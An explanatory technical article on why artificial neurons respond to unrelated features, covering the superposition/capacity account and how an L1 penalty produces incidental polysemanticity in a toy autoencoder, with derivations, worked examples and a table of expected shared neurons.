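# Regularisation and neural noise as causes of neurons that respond to unrelated features

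## Why would a neuron respond to unrelated features at all?

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function. One way to study what a trained network has learned is to look at what each neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable feature. For example, the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have long studied, contain neurons that detect curves. Other neurons respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron deeper in the same network, number 233 in the layer inception5a, that seems to respond to a mix of dog noses and metal poles, and maybe boats. It also shows a neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds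 to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Introductions such as AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* use an example from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues), a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog". A neuron that responds to two or more unrelated features is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is monosemantic. Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for a neuron whose response depends on several task variables. Black and colleagues treat polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as equivalent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, distinguishes them because the proposed advantage of mixed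 selectivity is that it makes the activity of a population of neurons richer across task conditions, which is a separate matter from how many features fit into a layer.

Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and checking whether they fall into several distinct groups, and they find many such neurons. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent. A neuron with no short explanation need not be polysemantic, since it may follow no pattern that anyone can name. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a multi-agent system that sorts one neuron's activations into separate clusters of meaning, because a single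 description per neuron does worse. Top-activating inputs can also mislead. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others in which random directions in a network's activations gave coherent-looking groups about as often as real neurons did.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated features, is the capacity explanation: the network has more features to represent than neurons, so some neurons represent more than one. But other influences can act on a network during training whether or not it has enough neurons. One is a penalty on large weights or activations. An L1 penalty adds to the training loss a term proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Its pull towards zero stays equally strong however small a value becomes, so it drives small values to exactly zero. Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size,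 so its pull fades as the weight shrinks. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of squared weights (an L2 penalty). Another influence is neural noise, the random perturbation of hidden activations during computation, in a brain or in a network in training. Whether penalties and noise can make neurons polysemantic on their own is a newer question than the capacity explanation, and it is hard to pose until that explanation is exact.

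### Many features, few neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave the exact version of this explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They acknowledge that earlier papers had speculated along the same lines and that the mathematics of compressed sensing is closely related. They added a network small enough to inspect completely, in which features demonstrably share neurons, for a reason that one can write down.

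The network is an autoencoder: it squeezes its input through a narrow hidden layer and tries to reproduce the input on the other side. The input $x$ has $n$ coordinates, and each coordinate is one feature. Feature $i$ is absent ($x_i = 0$) most of the time; with probability $p$ it is present and takes a random value between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has $m$ neurons, fewer than $n$. Each feature has an encoding $W_i$, a vector of $m$ weights that fixes how strongly the feature drives each hidden neuron. With the encodings stacked as the rows of a matrix $W$, the hidden activations are $h = W^T x$ and the output is

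$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W W^T x + b),$$

where $b$ is a vector of adjustable offsets, the biases, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. (Elhage and colleagues store the encodings as columns, so the product appears in their paper as $W^T W$.) Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, in which the weight $I_i$ stands for the importance of feature $i$.

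Before the ReLU, output $i$ equals

$$|W_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i .$$

The term in $x_i$ is the signal. The sum over the other features is interference, which vanishes only if the encodings are perpendicular to each other. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature either goes unrepresented or overlaps with at least one other.

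Take away the ReLU and overlap never pays. For the linear network Elhage and colleagues adapt an older result and arrive at a loss of the form

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i (1 - |W_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2 .$$

The left-hand sum falls whenever a feature gets an encoding of length one. The right-hand sum rises whenever two encodings overlap, by enough that encoding feature number $m+1$ never reduces the total. So a linear network keeps the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest, however rare the features are.

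The ReLU makes some interference harmless. Suppose that exactly one feature, $i$, is present, at full strength. The loss from interference is then $\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$, with the overlap inside the ReLU. If two encodings point in opposing directions, their overlap is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the right answer for an absent feature. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, though it shrinks the true signals a little. Overlapping features still interfere when they appear in the same input, but this rarely happens if features are sparse. If each feature is present independently with probability $p$, a given pair appears together with probability $p^2$. The benefit of representing one more feature therefore scales with $p$, while the loss from a negative overlap scales with $p^2$, so the benefit outweighs the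 loss when features are rare enough.

Geometry also helps in networks with many neurons. Only $m$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. Shi and colleagues caution that near-right angles between pairs do not guarantee that one can read a sum of many features back out. That also depends on how many features appear together.

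The trained networks behave as the argument predicts. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in a two-dimensional hidden layer. When the features were always present, the network encoded the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it encoded four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it encoded all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The pattern was similar with twenty features and five dimensions, where the less important features began to share dimensions before the more important ones did.

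Representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions, is what Elhage and colleagues call superposition.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single hidden neuron, with encodings $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -1$ and no bias. The neuron's activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$.

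If only the first feature is present, $h$ is positive, so the first output equals $x_1$ and the second is zero. If only the second is present, $h$ is negative and the roles swap. If neither is present, everything is zero. The code fails only when both are present. Two features of equal strength cancel, and both outputs are zero, as if the input were empty. If the strengths differ, the output for the stronger feature is too low and the output for the weaker one is zero, so each is off by exactly the smaller of the two values. The code works for single features because the two encodings have opposite signs. If both were $+1$, the neuron would carry $x_1 + x_2$, and either feature alone would activate both outputs.

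Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for two features that are either on or off, each on with probability $p$. If the features share a neuron, both outputs are wrong when both features are on, so the error is $2p^2$. If the neuron represents only one feature and the other is always reported as off, the error is $p$. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. For features present one time in a hundred, the errors are 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a factor of fifty. The threshold depends on how the neuron is read. If the network outputs the average of the missing feature instead of zero, the error without sharing is $p(1-p)$, and the same sharing code gives a lower error only when $p$ is below one third.

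The example also depends heavily on the ReLU. With it, the output explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as features become rare. The best linear readout of the same neuron explains exactly half at any $p$, because each feature always contributes half of the neuron's variance. A researcher who tests a layer with linear probes could therefore conclude that a feature is barely present even though the next layer can read it easily.

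Elhage and colleagues tested the same case by training ten networks with two features and one hidden dimension at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance, and discarding the worst. The second feature was either not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or had it to itself. The borders between these outcomes were sharp, like those between ice, water and steam in a phase diagram. According to Shi and colleagues, an exact calculation by Tom McGrath found another regime in the version without biases. When both features are common and important, both weights can settle near 0.71, and then neither feature is represented well.

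### Which features get a dimension to themselves

With many features of unequal importance one needs a way to keep accounts. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity that a layer spends on feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{|W_i|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2} .$$

The sum runs over all features including $i$ itself, so the denominator is $|W_i|^4$ plus the squared overlaps with all other features. A feature that is perpendicular to all others has $C_i = 1$. In the example above, each feature has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Three encodings at 120 degrees to each other in a plane have overlaps of $-1/2$, so each has $1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$. A feature with no encoding counts as zero. The capacities across the layer add up to at most $m$, so one can think of $C_i$ as the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. Elhage and colleagues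 had earlier derived the same quantity differently and called it dimensionality; Shi and colleagues show that the two formulas are identical. In networks that Elhage's group trained to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the capacities of individual features clustered at a few values, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

Scherlis and colleagues then treat training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. Suppose that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss. At the optimum, a little more capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$, for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its rate is still above $\lambda$ at that point, and no capacity if its rate is below $\lambda$ from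 the start. Only features between these extremes share dimensions.

To put numbers on the boundaries they chose a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The task is to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, from independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss comes to

$$(k-1)\sum_i (|W_i|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 .$$

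Here $k$ is the kurtosis of a feature, the average of its fourth power, which measures how heavy the tails of its distribution are. A Gaussian has $k = 3$, and many authors subtract this 3 to get the excess kurtosis. Rare features have heavy tails. If a feature is present with probability $p$ and, when present, takes a value uniformly distributed around zero, then $k = 9/(5p)$. Rarity therefore multiplies the reward for giving each encoding the right length without changing the penalty for overlap.

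In this network, with $\lambda$ scaled to the same units as importance, a feature gets a full dimension if $v_i > \lambda$ and nothing if $v_i < 2\lambda/(k-1)$. Between these thresholds, it gets a fraction of a dimension that grows linearly with importance. When features are present one time in ten, $k$ is 18 and features share dimensions if $v_i$ is between about $0.12\lambda$ and $\lambda$. When they are present one time in a hundred, the lower threshold is about $0.01\lambda$. When $k$ is 3 or less, this range disappears and the $m$ most important features each get their own dimension.

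People usually take from the paper by Scherlis and colleagues that the most important features are represented cleanly, moderately important ones share dimensions, and the least important are left out. This holds firmly for the squaring network. When Scherlis and colleagues tried other activation functions on their own task, the map of outcomes kept its general shape. The pattern did not always hold in Elhage's autoencoder. With six features in three dimensions, it put a feature in a shared direction even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than any other, though this did not happen with six features in five dimensions. The budget argument applies to other networks that meet its assumptions, but the exact boundaries between outcomes depend on the model.

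### Polysemantic neurons without overlap

The capacity formula depends only on the lengths and inner products of encodings, and rotating the hidden space doesn't change either. A feature with capacity 1 therefore has its own dimension, but that dimension need not line up with a single neuron.

If two neurons encode two features as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both encodings by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Both neurons now respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. The encodings are still perpendicular, so they don't overlap. Each feature still has capacity 1, and rotating the encodings back recovers the original values without loss. Superposition is a relation among the encodings, whereas polysemanticity depends on how they lie relative to the neuron axes. When a layer of $m$ neurons represents more than $m$ features,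 some neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in the rotated pair. Scherlis and colleagues draw rotation and overlap side by side, but study only overlap.

Whether a rotation makes any difference to a network depends on the layer. The hidden layer of Elhage's autoencoder is linear, so replacing $W$ by $WO$, where $O$ is any rotation, leaves $WW^T$ and every output unchanged. The axes of such a layer are arbitrary, and there is no point in asking what a single neuron in it represents. The question makes sense in a layer with a privileged basis, where the axes are special. An activation function such as ReLU on the hidden layer is enough to create a privileged basis, since it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues mention that an L1 penalty on the hidden layer would also create one. Rotating the encoding $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees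 raises the sum of its absolute values from 1 to 1.41, which increases an L1 penalty, but the sum of its squares stays at 1, so an L2 penalty does not change.

Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model so that they could study individual neurons. They used ten features and five neurons, trained a thousand networks at each level of sparsity, and examined the best. When features were present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic and half of the features were not represented. When features were present between about 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron and the next three shared the other two. Between 5 and 8 per cent, eight features were spread over the five neurons and every neuron was polysemantic. They concede a serious weakness in this setup, since the network doesn't need the hidden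 ReLU and learns to bypass it where possible.

So Elhage and colleagues changed the task to computing absolute values, which requires the ReLU because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A model with a hundred features and forty neurons showed the same progression, from neurons that each responded to one feature when features were common to neurons that responded to many when each feature was present one time in a thousand. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. The main feature would cause nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the other features would show up only in weaker ones. Researchers had already described language-model neurons with this pattern. Elhage and colleagues treat the resemblance as only suggestive and say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

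### What the explanation leaves open

The capacity explanation has since become the standard one. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as widely accepted, and *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theory text from July 2026, introduces polysemantic neurons and superposition together and explains the neurons by superposition. Shi and colleagues are more reserved in their September 2026 survey. They accept that toy models establish the trade-off between representing more features and tolerating interference. But they deny that a polysemantic neuron in a trained network is by itself evidence of that trade-off, because rotation also produces such neurons, and regularisation or noise can produce them in a layer with spare width. They also note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model. Shi and colleagues define superposition as overlapping encodings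 whose features can still be read back, which two features in a wide layer could satisfy, and they count features per dimension separately.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways in which neurons might mix features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Two features that correlate in the data may end up on one neuron as a weighted blend. Some computations also need mixtures. For example, a small ReLU network that multiplies $x$ by $y$ uses neurons that respond to $x + y$ and $x - y$, which look polysemantic to an observer who thinks in terms of $x$ and $y$. Finally, training may stop at a solution that is good but not the best. The author acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of any of this in a real model, and thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of the polysemantic neurons people see. The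 last possibility still deserves attention because it reverses the reasoning about sparsity.

When $m$ is at least $n$, each feature can have its own neuron, with encoding length 1 and no overlaps. The output then equals the input, the loss is zero, and every capacity is 1. No arrangement has a lower loss, so the capacity explanation gives no reason for any two features to overlap. Training can also find an arrangement without overlaps. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model to compute the absolute values of three features with six neurons, the number required, each feature got its own pair, one neuron for positive values and one for negative.

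Sparsity keeps the error from sharing a neuron small even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own ($m \ge n$). If two features sit on the same neuron with opposite signs while another neuron stands idle, the error is still $2p^2$, or 0.0002 for features present one time in a hundred. The pull towards separate neurons comes only from the rare inputs in which both features appear, and the essay suggests that explicit regularisation or the randomness of gradient descent could swamp it. A small force can then decide whether the features share a neuron, and the direction of that force is hard to predict from the task loss.

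## How can an L1 penalty put two features on one neuron when neurons are spare?

Training starts from random weights, so some neurons happen to respond slightly more to a given feature than others do. Gradient descent amplifies these differences until the network represents the feature reliably. If something in training also pushes activations towards zero, the neuron that initially responded most to the feature tends to become the only one representing it. Researchers call this a winner-take-all dynamic. If the same neuron initially responds most to two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both, even if many other neurons are unused.

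Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues make this argument in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a paper for a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They use the term "incidental polysemanticity" for sharing that arises from random initial weights and training dynamics even though there are enough neurons. In the abstract, they name two causes, regularisation and neural noise. They had already worked out the case of an L1 penalty in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), using a model simple enough that one can follow individual weights through training.

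### The model

The network is the toy autoencoder described above, but without biases. It uses the same weights $W$ for encoding and decoding, so its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(WW^Tx)$. It has at least as many neurons as features ($m \ge n$), so a shortage of neurons cannot explain any sharing. The training set has one input per feature, containing only that feature at strength 1. Training adds an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the hidden activations.

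When feature $i$ is the only one present, the hidden activations are its encoding $W_i$. The penalty on that input is therefore $\lambda \|W_i\|_1$, where $\|W_i\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the $m$ weights in $W_i$. Summing over all $n$ inputs gives $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of all weights in $W$, so in this model a penalty on activations is the same as a penalty on weights. This would not hold if two features could appear together, because each activation would then be a sum of two weights, which might partly cancel.

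The weights start as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which gives every encoding a length close to one. The penalty must be weak enough that it doesn't push all the weights to zero at once. The force that makes a weight grow is at most as large as the weight itself, so $\lambda$ must be below roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$.

*Incidental polysemanticity* argues that two of these simplifications make little difference. If the encoder and decoder had separate weights, training would still make them more alike, because each reinforces the other, and they would end up almost identical if they started small or had some weight decay. If the features were arbitrary perpendicular directions in the input instead of single coordinates, the training dynamics would be the same up to a fixed linear transformation of the encoder.

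On an input with only feature $i$, output $j$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)$. The network reproduces every training input perfectly if all encodings have length one and no two encodings have a positive inner product. These conditions hold if each feature has its own neuron, and they still hold if two features share a neuron with weights $+1$ and $-1$, as in the two-feature example above. A perfect solution can mix these arrangements, with zero, one or two features on each neuron.

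### Three forces on an encoding

The training loss is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (1-|W_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \|W_i\|_1 \Big].$$

Gradient descent moves each encoding in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. Apart from a constant factor of 4, which one can absorb by rescaling $\lambda$ and the unit of time, the movement is

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = (1-|W_i|^2)\,W_i \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,W_j \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(W_i).$$

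Here $t$ is training time, roughly the number of training steps. The equation has three terms, and *Incidental polysemanticity* treats them as three forces.

The term $(1-|W_i|^2)W_i$ is the feature benefit. It lengthens the encoding $W_i$ until its length reaches one, and it acts on each weight in proportion to the weight's size. The sum over other features is interference, which pushes $W_i$ away from any encoding less than 90 degrees from it. Encodings at larger angles exert no force because the ReLU removes their effect on the output. The last term is regularisation, where the L1 penalty pulls each weight towards zero with constant strength $\lambda$.

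### How one neuron comes to represent a feature

Leave interference aside for now. Consider the weight $W_{ik}$, which connects feature $i$ to neuron $k$. The feature benefit makes its absolute value grow at rate $(1-|W_i|^2)|W_{ik}|$, while regularisation makes it shrink at rate $\lambda$. The growth depends on the size of the weight and the shrinkage doesn't. They balance when the weight has size

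$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1-|W_i|^2}.$$

Weights above this threshold grow and weights below it shrink. Moreover, the threshold rises as the encoding gets longer, since $1-|W_i|^2$ then gets smaller.

With $\lambda = 0.15$, an encoding with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 on three neurons has a squared length of 0.45, so the threshold is $0.15/0.55$, or about 0.27. At first the two larger weights grow and the smallest shrinks. This lengthens the encoding, which raises the threshold. The threshold passes the second weight when that weight is just under 0.47, and the second weight then shrinks too. Eventually only the first neuron has a nonzero weight, which settles at about 0.91, where the feature benefit and the penalty cancel. With a weaker penalty, it would settle closer to one.

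The weights never change their order by size. If two nonzero weights in the same encoding have sizes $a$ and $b$, the penalty shrinks both at the same rate $\lambda$, so it cancels in the difference $a-b$, which grows at rate $(1-|W_i|^2)(a-b)$. Without interference, the feature ends up on the neuron that had the largest weight at the start, even if that weight was only slightly larger than the others.

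One might still ask why the process doesn't stop with several neurons left. In a wide layer, the length of an encoding settles quickly and then changes only slowly. Setting the rate of change of $|W_i|^2$ to zero gives $(1-|W_i|^2)|W_i|^2 = \lambda\|W_i\|_1$, and with this the threshold becomes

$$\theta = \frac{|W_i|^2}{\|W_i\|_1} = \frac{\sum_k |W_{ik}|^2}{\sum_k |W_{ik}|}.$$

The threshold is an average of the sizes of the nonzero weights, in which larger weights count for more. As long as an encoding has several unequal weights left, the smallest is therefore below the threshold and the largest is above it. When only one weight is left, the threshold equals its size and it stops changing. For weights freshly drawn from a normal distribution, the threshold is about 1.25 standard deviations, so roughly 79 per cent of the weights begin to shrink as soon as the length has settled.

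A weight that has reached zero also stays there. The University of Edinburgh teaching note *sparsity and L1* explains that an L1 penalty rises as soon as a weight leaves zero, and that a strong enough penalty rises by more than the training error falls. In the autoencoder, the feature benefit on a new weight of size $\epsilon$ is only $(1-|W_i|^2)\epsilon$, whereas the pull towards zero is $\lambda$ however small the weight is. A squared penalty would not concentrate an encoding on one weight, because it would shrink all the encoding's weights in proportion.

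### How long it takes

The strength of the penalty determines how fast weights disappear. Regularisation reduces a weight by at most $\lambda$ per unit of time. At the start, an encoding has $m$ weights of size about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so few of them can disappear before a time of about $1/(\lambda\sqrt{m})$. The length of the encoding stays close to one, so when $m'$ weights are left, each has grown to about $1/\sqrt{m'}$ and takes longer to remove. The last few weights have sizes comparable to one, and removing all but one of them takes about $1/\lambda$.

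The L1 norm is a convenient way to follow this process. If $m'$ weights of size $1/\sqrt{m'}$ are left, their absolute values add up to $\sqrt{m'}$, so the norm falls as the encoding concentrates on fewer neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* divides its course into three phases:

$$\|W_i(t)\|_1 \approx \begin{cases} \sqrt{m} & \text{for } t \le \dfrac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{m}} \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{\lambda t} & \text{for } \dfrac{1}{\lambda\sqrt{m}} \le t \le \dfrac{1}{\lambda} \\[2mm] 1 & \text{for } t \ge \dfrac{1}{\lambda} \end{cases}$$

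These expressions are correct up to constant factors. The middle phase comes from adding up the rates of change of all the nonzero weights, which gives

$$\frac{d\|W_i\|_1}{dt} = (1-|W_i|^2)\,\|W_i\|_1 - \lambda m'.$$

With the length close to one, $1-|W_i|^2$ is about $\lambda\|W_i\|_1$, so the right-hand side is about $-\lambda(m' - \|W_i\|_1^2)$. The bracketed difference measures how unequal the remaining weights are. If their spread relative to their average stays roughly constant, the difference remains proportional to $\|W_i\|_1^2$, and $\|W_i\|_1$ falls at a rate proportional to $\lambda\|W_i\|_1^2$. Up to constants, the solution is $1/(1/\sqrt{m} + \lambda t)$, which barely changes at first and then falls as $1/(\lambda t)$.

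Victor Lecomte's script, *Numerical simulation of the sparsification of an encoding affected by feature benefit*, compares this formula with a direct simulation of one encoding. The encoding has 100,000 weights, a penalty of 0.00001 and no interference from other features. At each step, the script updates all the weights and deletes those that have reached zero, until one is left. It also tracks the relative spread of the remaining weights, on which the derivation depends. With all hidden constants set to one, the formula predicts that about 5,800 weights remain at time 1,000, about 94 at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000, which is $1/\lambda$.

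### When two features have the same best neuron

Each feature's encoding has evolved independently, so nothing prevents two features from settling on the same neuron. Whether they can stay there depends on interference between them, which the argument has so far ignored.

*Incidental polysemanticity* argues informally that interference is weak early in training. The inner product of two random encodings is about as likely to be negative as positive, and its size is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Each positive inner product adds its square, about $1/m$, to the force that opposes $W_i$, so with $n$ features the total is about $n/m$. The feature benefit in the same direction is $(1-|W_i|^2)|W_i|^2$, which doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, as long as the encoding isn't yet close to length one. Interference is therefore much weaker than the feature benefit in a layer with many more neurons than features.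 When $m$ is close to $n$, the two forces have similar magnitudes, and this part of the argument is weakest.

Early positive overlaps also disappear quickly. Interference changes both encodings in a pair, reducing a positive inner product at a rate of $|W_i|^2 + |W_j|^2$ times its value, so the overlap decays exponentially. The change is spread over many neurons, so in a wide layer it has little effect on which neuron has the largest weight.

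When each encoding has only a few nonzero weights, two encodings may have just one neuron in common, say neuron $k$. Their inner product is then $W_{ik}W_{jk}$, and interference can affect only the two weights on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues say that two features collide when they have their largest weight on the same neuron.

If the two weights have opposite signs, their inner product is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so each weight continues to grow as if the other feature didn't exist. This is a benign collision, and it ends with one feature having a weight of about $+1$ and the other about $-1$ on the same neuron.

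If the two weights have the same sign, the collision is malign. The inner product is positive, and interference pushes $W_{ik}$ towards zero with strength $|W_{ik}|W_{jk}^2$ and $W_{jk}$ with strength $|W_{jk}|W_{ik}^2$. The smaller weight is pushed harder. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, the push is 0.054 on the larger and 0.108 on the smaller. One of the weights soon drops to zero, and sometimes both do. A feature that loses its weight on this neuron can still end up on another if its encoding has other nonzero weights.

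Training therefore takes two encodings that start out close to perpendicular and makes them point in exactly opposite directions. In a layer of 256 neurons, the largest weight of a random encoding is about 0.19, roughly three times the typical size of $1/16$. If two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with opposite signs, that neuron contributes only about $-0.035$ to their inner product.

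### How many neurons end up shared

By symmetry, the largest weight of feature $j$ is equally likely to be on any of the $m$ neurons. The probability that it is on the same neuron as the largest weight of feature $i$ is $1/m$, and the probability that the signs are opposite is one half. A given pair of features therefore has a benign collision with probability $1/2m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of benign collisions is

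$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

The number of pairs grows with the square of $n$, as in the birthday problem, where a group of just 23 people is likely to contain two with the same birthday. The table below gives the expected numbers for 256 features.

| Hidden neurons | Expected shared neurons | As a share of all neurons | Features on a shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
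| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.006% | 0.8% |

The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than about 16,400 neurons, 64 times as many as there are features. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare coincidences roughly do, about 63 per cent of training runs at that width would still produce at least one shared neuron. The capacity explanation does not account for sharing at any of these widths. Getting rid of incidental sharing by widening the layer would require a number of neurons comparable to $n^2$.

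Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 hidden neurons, then counted the polysemantic neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that the number falls in proportion to $1/m$, as predicted, and that the factor of one quarter seems fairly accurate. In a reply to a reader, one author adds that all the final weights in these experiments were either 0 or close to $+1$ or $-1$, which means the features had settled on individual neurons.

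The agreement is good evidence for the mechanism in this model, because nobody fitted the prediction to the results. The prediction's form and constant come from the probability that two random encodings have their largest weights on the same neuron with opposite signs. If sharing had a different cause, that cause would have to produce the same dependence on $m$ and the same constant by coincidence.

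It is a little surprising, though, that the formula works when $m$ equals $n$, because it counts pairs of features, and several features may have their largest weight on the same neuron. Only about 40 of 256 neurons are expected to hold the largest weight of at least one feature with a positive sign and at least one with a negative sign. But malign collisions also displace many features, and some of these will land on a neuron that already represents another feature with the opposite sign. If each neuron has one positive and one negative place, and the displaced features settle at random in the places still free, the expected number of shared neurons rises back to about 64. At 4,096 neurons, displacement hardly matters, and both counts are about 4.

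### The penalty doesn't favour sharing

With an L1 penalty, the loss is the same whether every feature has its own neuron or some features share a neuron with opposite signs, so the penalty doesn't favour sharing. When all weights are $\pm1$, both arrangements have zero reconstruction error, an L1 norm of 1 for each encoding, and a total penalty of $n\lambda$. In practice the weights settle at a magnitude slightly below one, but that magnitude is the same in both arrangements, so the losses remain equal.

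No other arrangement has a lower loss. An encoding of length $r$ has an L1 norm of at least $r$, and equals $r$ only when all its weight is on one neuron, so each feature adds at least as much to the loss as its best single-neuron encoding would. All features can reach this minimum together as long as no two sit on the same neuron with the same sign. Every arrangement that does this has the lowest possible loss, whether it has no shared neurons or $n/2$ of them.

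The L1 penalty preserves whichever arrangement chance has produced. Suppose that two features share a neuron and another neuron is idle. To move one of the features to the idle neuron, training would have to pass through encodings that use both neurons. Halfway through the move, the feature's encoding lies at 45 degrees to both neuron axes. Its L1 norm there is 1.41, as in the rotation example above, so the penalty is about $0.41\lambda$ higher than at either end. Small steps of gradient descent therefore lead back to the shared neuron. The threshold also prevents the move. Once a single weight remains, the threshold equals that weight, so a weight on the idle neuron could grow only if it were larger than the existing one. Shi and colleagues similarly summarise the result by saying that the random starting weights bring several features close to one neuron, and regularisation or noise preserves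 the arrangement.

Training produces about as many shared neurons as a random choice among the arrangements with the lowest loss would, which also supports this reading. In a random arrangement, feature $i$ occupies one sign of one neuron. That leaves $2m-1$ places for feature $j$, one of which is the opposite sign of the same neuron. Since there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is $n(n-1)/2$ divided by $2m-1$, which is again almost exactly $n^2/4m$.

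With 256 features and 256 neurons, such an arrangement has on average 64 neurons that represent two features, 128 that represent one, and 64 that represent none. By the capacity measure of Scherlis and colleagues, each of the 128 features on a shared neuron has only half a dimension, while 64 dimensions go unused. A network that divided its capacity to avoid all overlap would use those 64 dimensions. Leaving them unused does not increase the training loss here, because the overlap causes no error on any training input.

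The strength of the penalty doesn't appear in $n^2/4m$ either. Within the range that the model allows, a weaker penalty slows the process but doesn't make features less likely to share a neuron. If training stops long before time $1/\lambda$, each feature's encoding is still spread over many neurons, with none clearly dominant.

A reader of the 2023 report asked why the penalty was needed, since a benign collision does not increase the loss with or without it. The reply was that without the penalty, every neuron would have nonzero weights for every feature, but this would mean little because the layer would have no privileged basis. The lowest loss would then require only that any two encodings be at least 90 degrees apart. With the penalty, each feature has to be on a single neuron, so most pairs of features end up exactly perpendicular and a few exactly opposed.

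### How far the model reaches

The link between the starting weights and the final count rests on experiments for now, because the theory is incomplete. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues give strong results for how an encoding concentrates on one neuron when nothing interferes with it, but say they have no firm theory of the three forces acting together. They can't yet predict how likely the largest weight in an encoding is to remain the largest throughout training. It usually has the best chance, but a malign collision with another feature may remove it. To make the problem easier, they suggest studying the limit of a very weak penalty. Interference would then act much faster than regularisation, and one might be able to assume that no two encodings ever have a positive inner product.

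*Incidental polysemanticity* acknowledges that L1 regularisation is not very common and is not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. The argument needs some process that makes larger weights grow at the expense of smaller ones, and the paper studies the L1 penalty because it makes that process easy to analyse. It suggests looking for similar winner-take-all dynamics from other sources, such as nonlinear activation functions and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range. It is unclear whether these concentrate features on neurons in the same way in the networks people actually use. The workshop paper by Lecomte and colleagues adds neural noise as another cause.

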